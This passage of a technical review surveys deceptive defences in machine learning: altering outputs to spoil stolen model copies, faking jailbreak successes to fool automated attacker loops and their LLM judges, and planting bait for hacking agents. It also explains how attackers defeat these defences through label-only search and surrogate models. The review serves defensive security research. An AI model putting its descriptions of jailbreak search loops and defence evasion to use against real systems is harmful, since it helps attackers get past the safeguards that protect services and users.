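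### What gradient redirection achieved

The table shows the copy's error rate when the attacker's queries resemble the target's training data. "Cost" is the increase in the target's own error rate, in percentage points. Prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation are two earlier defences.

| Task | Cost | No defence | Prediction poisoning | Adaptive misinformation | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
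| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9.0% | 12.6% | 10.4% | **16.4%** |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 9.0% | 22.6% | 16.3% | **23.4%** |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1 | 35.5% | 43.0% | 38.2% | **43.4%** |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5 | 35.5% | 49.2% | 46.6% | **53.0%** |
| Birds (200 classes) | 1 | 40.3% | 49.6% | 53.8% | **54.1%** |
| Birds (200 classes) | 5 | 40.3% | 56.0% | **66.8%** | 60.7% |

Gradient redirection usually does best, but the copies remain useful. When the defence lowers the protected model's accuracy by one percentage point, the CIFAR-10 copy still labels almost 84% of pictures correctly. Small changes to the probabilities have little effect. An average total change of 0.2, which moves ten percentage points of probability between classes, raises the CIFAR-10 copy's error from 9.0% to 10.1%. A change of 0.5 raises it to 15.5%.

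### What other defences teach the copy

**A wrong training direction.** *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) introduced the defence of the same name, from which gradient redirection directly developed. The defence picks the altered answer whose training update makes the largest angle with the update the true answer would produce. It calculates these updates on a randomly initialised stand-in for the attacker's copy. The paper reports that the defence multiplies the copy's error rate by up to 85. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the undefended copy in that case must have been wrong less than 1.2% of the time, so the figure must come from an easy task.

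**Wrong answers to unfamiliar pictures.** Attackers often lack pictures like those the target was trained on, so they send whatever pictures they have. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) mislead attackers by answering these unfamiliar pictures incorrectly. If the target's highest probability for a picture falls below a threshold, the service treats the picture as unfamiliar and answers from a second network trained to avoid the correct label. On a flower-recognition task, the copy's accuracy fell to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defences reduced the target's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%.

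How well this defence works depends on which pictures the attacker chooses. In the CIFAR-10 test above, where the queries looked like the training data, it raised the copy's error by only 1.4 points and lowered the defended model's accuracy by one point.

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker's copy a backdoor while leaving it almost as accurate as it would otherwise be. The defence replaces the target's last layer and repeats three steps: train a stand-in for the copy on the new layer's answers, find a small patch that makes the stand-in predict a chosen class, and adjust the layer so that it also responds to the patch but otherwise answers normally. The attacker never sees the patch, but the copy learns the backdoor from the probabilities the target returns. On four datasets, adding the patch made the copies predict the chosen class for 57% to 92% of pictures.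 The target's owner can use the backdoor to prove theft or to disrupt the copy.

**True but useless facts.** *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) protects a language model from attackers who train a smaller one on its answers. Many attackers take names and concepts from one answer and ask about them next. Once a session looks suspicious, the service adds to its answers a sentence mentioning an obsolete or marginal topic, such as an abandoned medical theory. If the attacker asks about it, the answer is correct but leads to more topics of the same kind. With 500 queries, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 on medical exam questions from 62.3% to 54.1%. The average drop over five tests in medicine, finance and law was 6.2 points.

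### Whether attacks made on a spoiled copy transfer less

None of these evaluations answers this question. Mazeika and colleagues and Kariyappa and Qureshi mention adversarial examples as a reason to prevent copying, but measure only the copy's accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues do report "transfer performance", but this describes how well changes designed on the stand-in work on the copy. Orekondy and colleagues mainly report the copy's error rate, and Dai and Dong report agreement and accuracy. *D-ADD* (2025), a more recent defence that reduces copies' accuracy almost to chance, also uses accuracy to measure protection.

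Accuracy is a particularly poor measure for Jacobian-based augmentation, one of the attacks in these tests, which creates new queries by shifting pictures along the copy's gradients. *D-ADD* notes that the attack is meant to help craft adversarial examples, and that its copies have low accuracy even without a defence. A further drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the attack no longer serves its purpose.

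The clearest measurement of transfer comes from Wallace and colleagues, who adapted prediction poisoning to translation. For each sentence, their service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those too different from the original. It then returns the one whose training update points furthest from the original's, judged on a stand-in. They crafted nonsense attacks on the copy and sent them to the target:

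| Surrogate | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Copy, no defence | 38% |
| Copy, alternatives close to the original | 32.5% |
| Copy, looser limit | 29.5% |
| Copy, loosest limit | 27% |
| Separate model, trained on different data | 11.5% |

Steering the copy's training reduces transfer, but not by much. If 11.5% is the rate an attacker could reach without copying, the defence removed between a fifth and two-fifths of the advantage that copying gave. The test used 400 sentences, so the smallest reduction could be due to chance, though the largest probably isn't. The conditions also favoured the defender, because the copy had the same type of architecture as the stand-in and the attacker didn't try to undo the changes.

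He and colleagues also measured transfer, with simpler changes that don't steer the copy anywhere. The table shows their results for the news-topic classifier.

| What the target returns | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| Labels only | 94.5% | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Flattened probabilities | 94.5% | 90.9% | 53.3% |
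| Moderate random noise | 94.3% | 90.2% | 35.4% |
| Heavy random noise | 76.4% | 89.0% | 20.0% |

The copy's accuracy stays within two points throughout, while the transfer rate varies from 20% to 53%. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that moderate noise helps the defender or that flattening the probabilities made the target easier to attack. Moderate noise barely reduces accuracy for honest users.

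Architecture can also affect transfer much more than accuracy. When He and colleagues used the same small network to copy six different language models, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 89.3% to 90.5%, but transfer ranged from 27.7% to 47.5%. *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports that for image models too, copies with a different architecture from the target can be accurate and agree with it closely, yet produce attacks that transfer less well.

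HoneypotNet could even make adversarial examples transfer better from the copy to the target. The layer that answers public queries has learned to respond to the planted patch, just as the copy has. If attacks on the copy converge on something like the patch, as attacks on trapdoored models do, they may fool the target too. The owner might recognise these attacks, but Wang and colleagues don't test ordinary adversarial examples made on the copy.

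Spoiling the copy also helps less if the attacker has a good alternative. In Hong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks from a separately trained model transferred almost as well as attacks from an imitation of the target, so even a defence that made copying worthless would have gained little. In the translation test, copying more than tripled the transfer rate, so a defender had much more to gain.

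This gap in the evidence would be easy to fill. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a transfer test for any defence against adversarial examples, and *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) includes one for a system that blocks suspected copiers. Blocking almost always lowered the transfer rate. Gradient redirection might also do better if the defender chose the target direction z to make the copy's weak points differ from the target model's, instead of pushing all the copy's parameters upwards. Nobody seems to have tried this.

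### How attackers clean the answers

An attacker's simplest response to altered probabilities is to ignore them and train on the labels. The service can hardly falsify the labels when the attacker's queries resemble those of honest users.

*QUEEN* (2024) compares training on labels with recovery methods, which estimate the true probabilities from the altered ones. Without a defence, the copy reached 80.8% accuracy. Prediction poisoning cut that to 67.2%, but training on labels raised it to 73.1%, and the best recovery method raised it to 79.9%. *QUEEN*'s own defence limited a naive attacker's copy to 0.5% accuracy, but attackers who used labels or recovery methods still reached about 70%.

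Attackers can also counter these defences by averaging the model's answers to several altered versions of each picture, as *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes. In *QUEEN*'s comparison, averaging did not help attackers against prediction poisoning.

Mazeika and colleagues tested gradient redirection against only one countermeasure, training the copy on labels. This copy usually had a higher error rate than one trained on the altered probabilities, although it did better when the changes were large. They did not test the recovery methods that work well against prediction poisoning.

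Under adaptive misinformation, the service answers truthfully only when the target is confident, so an attacker can keep only the confident answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that few of the attacker's pictures would pass this filter, so the attacker would need many more queries. They add that the defender could make the true and false answers look equally confident. They report no experiments on either point.

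Ignoring the model's probabilities doesn't keep HoneypotNet's backdoor out of the copy. The patch still worked on at least 78% of pictures when the attacker used *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which copies a model from its labels alone. An attempt to prune the backdoor from a CIFAR-10 copy also failed.

An attacker can get around the knowledge honeypot more easily by spreading queries over many sessions, because its suspicion score resets with each one. With 20 sessions, the drop in agreement shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1, which is within the variation between runs. Filtering out answers that seemed irrelevant backfired because the filter also discarded useful ones, and agreement fell by up to 15.8 points.

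None of these tests of replies measured transfer. Across He and colleagues' four tasks, training on labels cut transfer by 8 to 15 points even without a defence, which suggests that it hurts an attacker who wants adversarial examples. Recovering the true probabilities should avoid that loss.

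## Misleading attackers that are language models

A jailbreak search changes words instead of pixels. The attacker uses language models to write prompts that might get past the target's refusals, and to mark the results. Most of these searches run the same loop:

1. An attacker model writes a prompt that disguises the forbidden request.
2. The target model answers.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores how fully the answer meets the request. It may also explain the score.
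4. The attacker model uses the answer and the score to write a better prompt. The loop ends when a score is high enough or the query budget runs out.

The judge's score serves the same purpose as the margin loss in an attack on an image classifier, and the defender can falsify the score in a similar way. But the attacker has no gradient to follow, and no ε limits how far a prompt may depart from the original request, so the defender can't guarantee protection within a fixed budget.

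Success is also harder to recognise. Someone attacking an image classifier can see that the label has changed, whereas a jailbreak attacker has to rely on the judge, which can be wrong. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gives an example of a judge that scored an off-topic defensive answer as a successful jailbreak. The defender can therefore fake success. An image service can't easily do that because it would have to return a wrong label, but a language model can return a fake answer in place of a refusal without withholding anything useful.

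### How false successes change the odds

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, compare refusing with faking success. They take the worst case for the defender, in which every prompt would draw a harmful answer if the defence missed it. Let β_D be the share of harmful answers the defence misses and β_A the share of real successes the judge overlooks. If the defence refuses everything it catches, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one recognised success in N attempts is

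$$1 - \big(1 - \beta_D(1-\beta_A)\big)^N$$

With β_D = 5% and β_A = 10%, each attempt has a 4.5% chance of success, and 50 attempts have a 90% chance of at least one success. Refusals are easy to recognise, so the attacker loses little time on them.

Now suppose the defence returns a fake success instead, and the judge accepts it with probability γ. The share of accepted answers that are real is then

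$$\eta = \frac{\beta_D(1-\beta_A)}{\beta_D(1-\beta_A) + \gamma(1-\beta_D)}$$

With γ = 70%, only about 6% of accepted answers are real. An attacker who has time to check K of them by hand succeeds with probability at most 1 − (1 − η)^K, where η is the fraction that are real. That is 6% for one check and 28% for five. The number of checks therefore limits the attacker, however many prompts the search tries. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that the argument fails where each result is easy to verify, as when an attacker can try a stolen key.

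### How ProAct fakes a success

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a defence called ProAct on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. **Watch for refusals.** A language model checks whether the target has refused the request. If not, the user gets the target's answer unchanged.
2. **Write a fake success.** A second model receives a short summary of the topic, which makes it less likely to produce something harmful. It writes a reply that looks like compliance, such as a meaningless string of emoji or hexadecimal digits that supposedly encodes the instructions.
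3. **Test the fake.** A stand-in for the attacker's judge assesses the reply. If it isn't convinced, its reasons go back to the second model for another try.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models released in 2024 and 2025, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-5-mini, with harmful requests from four benchmarks. The table shows the attack success rates averaged over all models and benchmarks.

| Attack | How it searches | No defence | ProAct |
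|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Refines single prompts | 34% | 0.6% |
| TAP | Explores a tree of prompts | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | Looks for varied single prompts | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | Plans and holds whole conversations | 85% | 42% |

The reported reduction of "up to 94%" comes from the best single result, in which TAP's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 94% to zero. The average reduction is 43 percentage points.

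Zhao and colleagues take these rates from the attack programs' own reports. A program that ProAct has fooled reports a success, so they must have removed these false successes somehow. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, they attribute roughly 70% of successful defences to a fooled judge, but only 29% to 56% for DAGR, depending on the model. The remaining attacks failed for other reasons, such as the target's own refusals.

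The tests favour the defender in one respect, because GPT-4.1-mini served both as the attacker's judge and as the stand-in on which ProAct tested its fakes. A different judge might be harder to fool, though when Zhao and colleagues gave 100 of the fakes to a judge based on GPT-5, it rated them 4.5 out of 5 on average for compliance.

### ProAct needs something to detect the attack

If the target answers a harmful request, ProAct does nothing. This probably explains much of X-Teaming's remaining success, since a conversation that approaches its goal gradually may never trigger a refusal. Other defences can supply the missing trigger. Zhao and colleagues combined ProAct with a system prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly, a filter on requests and a filter on answers. These are the average success rates on GPT-4.1-mini:

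| Other defence | X-Teaming, alone | X-Teaming, with ProAct | DAGR, alone | DAGR, with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 30% | 87% | 35% |
| Reminder | 80% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Request filter | 66% | 30% | 55% | 20% |
| Answer filter | 15% | 1% | 46% | 37% |

The answer filter alone stopped more X-Teaming attacks than ProAct alone, and the two together stopped nearly all of them. Against DAGR, adding the answer filter to ProAct made no real difference. ProAct seems to be most useful when a detector catches at least one attempt in an attack but can't be relied on to catch them all, because one convincing fake response can end the attacker's search.

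ProAct did less well in an outside test. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, and ProAct reduced their average success rate only from 58% to 42%. Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates, succeeded 73% of the time with ProAct and 82% without a defence.

Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct did not change the IFEval scores of the two models they checked. But IFEval tests instruction following with harmless tasks that a model rarely refuses, so ProAct would hardly ever have intervened. The users at risk are those whose legitimate questions the model wrongly refuses, because they would receive a meaningless code presented as an answer, which is worse than a plain refusal. A test on harmless questions that models often refuse would measure this harm.

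### Distorting the judge's score

Gong and colleagues' own defence, D-Judge, is the closest text equivalent of the false scores that AAA returns for images. It keeps the meaning of an answer, as AAA keeps the label, but changes how harmful the answer sounds. A small language model rewrites every answer, so D-Judge doesn't have to detect the attack first. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other. The attacker's judge then reports progress where there is none, and the attacker model builds on the wrong prompts.

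The defence reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 58% to 9%. Gong and colleagues judged success on the target's answer before it was rewritten, so a fooled judge could not affect the success rate.

They also measured how much a false score helps by misguiding the attacker's search and how much by stopping it early. X-Teaming succeeded 73% of the time without a defence and 17% with D-Judge. With D-Judge still in place but the search allowed to continue after a perfect score, it succeeded 31% of the time, so most of the protection came from misguiding the search. Rewriting answers to sound less harmful also lowered the success rate, but only to 35%.

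The choice of judge matters more. With one scoring scale, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 52% to 6% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65% to 35% when GPT-5.4 was. Honest users also receive rewritten answers, and the average score on MT-Bench fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. A language model marks MT-Bench answers, so part of that drop may come from D-Judge misleading that model.

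### Attackers with stricter judges

Soosahabi and Namsani tested a simpler fake, which combines a friendly opening, a harmless passage built from the shuffled words of the request, and a follow-up question. Six judges accepted between 43% and 98% of these replies. They also ran full attacks on two models, with 50 requests each, and used other language models and manual inspection to check which reported successes were real. When the defence blocked harmful answers, PAIR had five real successes on each model and GPTFuzz, another automated attack, had ten. With the fakes, PAIR had none and GPTFuzz had one in total, although GPTFuzz reported success on 48 of the 50 requests for each model.

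They then warned PAIR's judge that the target might return cooperative but useless answers, and made the attack confirm each success by repeating the prompt. The attack still accepted 35 fake successes, but it also found two real ones, compared with five under blocking. With only 50 requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

A panel of judges raises a more serious doubt. Under the most lenient voting rule that Soosahabi and Namsani compared, a panel of six accepted 71% of the fakes and missed 3% of the real successes. Under the strictest, it accepted 8% and missed 18%. By their own formula, the attacker gains a lot by switching from the most lenient rule to the strictest, though they describe the choice as a trade-off. If the defence misses 5% of harmful answers, the switch raises the upper bound on success from 7% to 35% for an attacker who checks one answer, and from 29%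 to 88% for one who checks five.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system intended to waste the attacker's effort as well as prevent harmful answers. Once the system detects a multi-turn jailbreak, it keeps the conversation going with vague replies. The paper measures the time and computation the attacker uses.

### Planting false leads for hacking agents

A hacking agent is a language model with tools. It probes a system, reads the response and chooses its next action, so a defender can mislead it through any file, web page or error message it reads. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates the first honeypots for such agents to late 2024. These honeypots contained hidden instructions that made an agent reveal what it was or sabotage its own attack.

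Bait planted in advance tends to lose its influence on attacking agents. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of planted bait on six models and found that it influenced fewer than 20% of the agents' first 20 steps on average. Their system instead invents new files and credentials as the agent explores, and keeps a record so that later answers stay consistent. They tested it with four attacker models on 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities. None of the 60 combinations of model and application led to a real compromise in three attempts, and 89.5% of the agents' claims of success relied on evidence from the decoy. But the real application stayed reachable throughout, so the protection lasted only while the agents preferred the bait.

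In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 prepares the defence before any attack. It reads the application's source code, lists the parts most at risk, and plans decoy pages, fake endpoints and fake credentials. A router then monitors each client. If a client uses one of these decoys or sends attack code to one of the listed parts, the router sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that contains a fake secret.

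Roh and colleagues compared this plan with no defence and with an extended version, in which a language model adds more bait during the attack and the router follows stricter rules. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 itself and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions in 2026, here running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 300 planned runs, 288 were valid. The table shows how many applications the attackers actually compromised.

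| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Planned bait and router | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The test in the first row is the least independent, because Roh and colleagues designed the defence using observations of Opus 4.8 on these tasks. In the second row, only 31 of the 40 runs with the planned bait were valid, but ARTEX didn't compromise the real application in any of the recorded invalid runs either.

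ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but against the copy. With the planned bait, it broke into the copy on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually identified ARTEX within about six requests and half a minute.

It is less clear how much of this protection came from deception. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the planned bait, the router identified the attacker without relying on the bait, from attack code sent to a listed part of the application. Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that blocked the attacker at that point, and they say their results don't show that redirecting attackers is better than blocking them. Blocking would, however, give the attacker a reason to try again from another address.

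The clearest evidence of deception is in ARTEX's reports. ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks with a defence, and on 20 of those it had no working exploit. In one run, it recognised a leaked password as a decoy when the login failed, yet reported the planted key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the two attackers are hard to compare because their instructions differed and Roh and colleagues recorded their answers differently.

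The router must recognise the same client from one request to the next, which was easy in these tests because each attacker had its own connection. An automated visitor that followed ordinary links never ended up on the fake application, but it didn't log in, search or upload files. A real user whom the router mistook for an attacker would stay on the fake application until someone intervened.

Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, but neither had a procedure for detecting deception. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that agents prompted about deception correctly identified honeypots 97% of the time, compared with 19% for agents without that prompt.

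## Attacks that do not depend on the false signal

An attacker who suspects deception can try to recognise it, as the prompted agents did with honeypots, but it is often easier to ignore the false signal and get a search direction from another source.

### Crafting the attack on an unrelated model

Luring affects only perturbations crafted on T, and Bernhard and colleagues assume the attacker will craft them there. An attacker can instead download a public model for the same task and craft the attack on that model, without ever querying T.

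*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured how well such attacks work on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. Of the 13 attacks tested, nine used only a surrogate, two used only queries, and two used both. The targets included ordinary models and nine defended ones from a public leaderboard. The table gives success rates for three of the strongest attacks, all using ordinary surrogates.

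| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L, top of the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | One surrogate | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| TREMBA | Four surrogates and queries | 90% | 4% | 1% |
| BASES | Ten surrogates and queries | 81% | 3% | 1% |

Square attack, which needs no surrogate, had the highest success rates against the two defended models, at 16% and 9%. Even with a perturbation limit of 16/255, TREMBA was the only surrogate-based attack to succeed more than 20% of the time against standard adversarial training.

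Luring usually protects an ordinary model, so the ordinary ResNet-50 is the relevant comparison. In Bernhard and colleagues' ImageNet test at the same budget, attacks crafted on T fooled M on 60% of pictures. LGV fooled the ResNet-50 on 90% without using anything from the defender. Its surrogate was a WideResNet-50, which has a similar architecture to the target, and this probably raised LGV's success rate.

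*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) gives a broader average, from nine transfer attacks on 163 target models. On 68 ordinary ImageNet models, the best attack raised the average error rate from 24% to 71% at 4/255. It therefore fooled the models on roughly 62% of the pictures they had classified correctly, about the same rate as attacks through T achieved against M. The targets differ, but there is no sign that an attacker would do worse by ignoring T.

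On CIFAR-10, attackers seem to do better by ignoring T. The best attack using surrogates left 12 ordinary models with less than 2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, whereas attacks through T left M with 30% at nearly the same budget. But the surrogates and targets seem to come from one code repository, so they are probably more alike than an outsider's surrogate and a company's model would be.

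Luring did best on SVHN, but even there M was vulnerable to attacks through Stack, a baseline in which Bernhard and colleagues retrained P and M together. At ε = 0.08, these attacks left M with 3% accuracy, compared with 48% for attacks through the luring network. An outsider couldn't build Stack, because it starts from M, but attacks through an independent surrogate might be nearly as effective. Nobody seems to have tried them against M on SVHN.

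### Searching with labels alone

AAA, DLD, random scaling and GCD falsify scores but keep the top label, so they do not move the decision boundary, where the label changes. Fu and colleagues say that DLD therefore neither helps nor hinders a label-only attack, and the same is true of the other three.

Many label-only attacks now work by ray search, which turns labels into a number the attacker can minimise. For a picture x with correct label y and a direction d, that number is the distance to the boundary:

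$$g(d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : F(x + r\,d) \neq y \,\}$$

F(x) is the label the model returns. With an ℓ∞ budget, d can simply say whether each colour value goes up (+1) or down (−1). The search then works as follows:

1. Choose a starting direction and find g(d) by halving. If the label is wrong at 40 colour steps and right at 20, try 30, and so on.
2. Reverse the signs for a block of pixels to get a new direction.
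3. Submit the picture changed by the old distance in the new direction. If the label is still right, the new direction is no better, and the attacker has spent only one query on it.
4. If the label is wrong, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction. Keep that direction if its distance is shorter.
5. Continue with smaller blocks until g(d) is within the budget ε.

The distance does the same job as the margin loss, but a defender can falsify it only by returning wrong labels.

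*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the number of queries this search needs. The attack takes its starting direction from the picture's frequency pattern, which requires no queries. It then reverses connected patches of that pattern together, whereas earlier methods cut the picture into equal blocks that could mix useful changes with harmful ones. The table gives success rates against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures at ε = 0.05, or about 13 colour steps. HopSkipJump is a well-known attack from 2020, and ADBA is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

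| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 99% | 100% |

With a limit of 3,000 queries, half of the successful attacks needed 39 or fewer. When Chen and colleagues proposed AAA in 2022, they could argue that an attacker without usable scores would need thousands of queries. That argument no longer holds for attackers who will accept any wrong label.

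DLD kept 61% accuracy in its worst case on a similar ImageNet network, with the same ε and 2,500 queries. A label-only attacker could probably have made the network misclassify nearly every picture with fewer than half as many queries. Adversarial training, which does move the decision boundary, was more robust, and Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded against it on about half of the ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries.

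At the same ε, the attack also works on commercial image-labelling services. It succeeded on 100% of the pictures sent to Google and Imagga, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent, after about 20 queries on average.

An attacker can combine the target model's labels with gradients from an unrelated surrogate model. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, and measured how small a change the attack could find. With labels alone, the average ℓ2 distortion after 10,000 queries corresponded to a typical change of about 4.6 colour steps per value. After adding gradients from two public models, the corresponding figure was 4.9 steps after 2,000 queries.

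Forcing one particular wrong label still takes many queries. Xu and colleagues' best label-only method for that task still needed changes of about 29 steps after 2,000 queries, and it took 20,000 queries to get them below 4 steps.

Label-only search is less useful against a decoy model. An attacker who searches using T's labels finds T's boundary, and the resulting image may still fail on M. To search M's boundary, the attacker needs M's labels. A system that flags disagreements between T and M can leak them.

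### What the defender has to keep secret

Security engineers usually assume an attacker will learn how a defence works, and rely on a secret they can replace if it leaks, such as a password. Deceptive defences depend on very different kinds of secrets.

| Defence | What must stay secret | Replacing it after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Luring network | M's parameters and its answers to the attacker's pictures | Train a new M and a new P |
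| Trapdoors | The signature that the detector checks | Retrain with new triggers |
| Trapdoors with random sampling | Which neurons the detector checks | Draw a new sample at once |
| AAA and DLD | The settings of the curve, such as τ and h | Change the settings |
| Random scaling | The factor used for each answer | Automatic, since every query gets a new factor |
| HoneypotNet | The patch that triggers the copy's backdoor | Use a new patch, which affects only future copies |
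| Fake successes and planted bait | Which answers, files or pages are false | Generate new ones |

M is the most valuable of these secrets and the hardest to replace. A leaked M would also make a good surrogate for its successor.

Defenders can easily replace some of these secrets, but attackers can often recover the new ones, as with a trapdoor's signature or the settings of a curve, or succeed without them, as with random scaling. Randomly sampling neurons also failed to protect the trapdoor detector.

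Replacing a secret also does nothing against attacks that don't depend on it. A new τ doesn't slow down a label-only search, and a new P doesn't affect an attack from an unrelated surrogate.

### Obfuscated gradients

Defences have misled researchers before by disrupting the attacker's search without making the model more robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left the attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially. Adversarial training, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

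A step with no usable derivative can make the gradient missing or wrong, random changes to the input can make it vary from query to query, and a very long computation can make it vanish or explode.

The attack they developed for missing or wrong gradients applies almost directly to luring. Suppose a defence passes the picture through a function g before the classifier f, and g(x) is close to x. The attacker runs the full model forwards but ignores g when calculating the gradient:

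$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

When P takes the role of g and M the role of f, this removes the Jacobian of P, the factor that makes the attacker's gradient point in a different direction from M's. The attacker needs M's parameters to do this, so much of a luring defence's protection comes from hiding M.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a defence obfuscates gradients:

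- Single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks fail on some pictures even with an unlimited perturbation budget.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that checking for them is not a conclusive test, because some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not cover every case.

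Bernhard and colleagues report that iterative gradient attacks reduced T's accuracy almost to zero, and they take this as a sign that P does not mask gradients. This is reasonable evidence about T, since following T's gradients does lead an attacker to images that fool it. But luring depends on T being easy to fool, and is meant to protect M.

T's gradients are clearly a worse guide for attacking M than other sources are. On SVHN at ε = 0.03, M kept 81% accuracy against attacks through T but 0% against PGD run directly on M. The result with Stack also supports this conclusion. This closely resembles the second warning sign, because an attacker with T's exact gradients does worse than one who gets a direction from another source.

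Luring is meant to have this effect, so finding it doesn't refute the method. But it means that the headline score, M's accuracy on attacks crafted through T, measures how badly T misleads the attacker and is only weak evidence of how hard M is to fool.

### Whether disclosure helps the attacker

Fenaux and colleagues ask whether a service should reveal that its model has a defence. They count a model as defended if it comes from a public collection of robust classifiers, most of which use adversarial training or a similar method.

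An attacker does better when the surrogate and target are both defended or both ordinary. In the conference version of the study by Fenaux and colleagues, defended surrogates raised the error rate of defended targets by an average of 8.1 percentage points over all nine attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5 for ordinary surrogates. Against ordinary targets, the increase was 19.3 points with defended surrogates and 71.4 with ordinary ones. The defended surrogate's robustness made little difference, so the attacker mainly needs to know whether the target has a defence.

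Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern. Robust surrogates raised success rates against robust ImageNet models by 6.4 points on average, and the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Robust surrogates lowered success against an ordinary model by 35 points. The gradients of robust models were also more similar to each other than to those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures.

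Fenaux and colleagues then treat the choice as a game in which each side picks an ordinary or a defended model, the attacker to raise the target's error rate and the defender to lower it. The table shows that error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the better transfer attacks.

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

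If the service announces that it uses a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4%. If it doesn't announce this, both sides can do better by varying their choices than by always making the same one. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate 5.3% of the time, and the expected error rate is 36.07%. The announcement therefore leaves the defender with an error rate 0.34 points higher.

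Disclosing the defence helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker 0.18 points on ImageNet, or nine pictures in 5,000. Matching the attack to the target can matter a great deal, but disclosure adds little because an attacker who knows nothing would nearly always guess that the model is defended.

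The harm from disclosure also depends on a rule of the game that requires a defender who discloses to commit to one kind of model. Announcing only the probabilities would not harm the defender. If the attacker knows that the service uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, either surrogate still gives an expected error rate of 36.07%. The defender needs to hide only which model is currently answering, and can replace that secret by choosing again at random.

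Neither study included a deceptive defence, which disclosure would probably weaken much more. An attacker who learns that the target was adversarially trained can change surrogates, but the target is still robust. If the defence is AAA or DLD, the attacker can ignore the scores and search with labels, against which neither defence offers any protection. Even without disclosure, an attacker could switch to labels once the scores stop helping.

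## Comparison with detection and robust training

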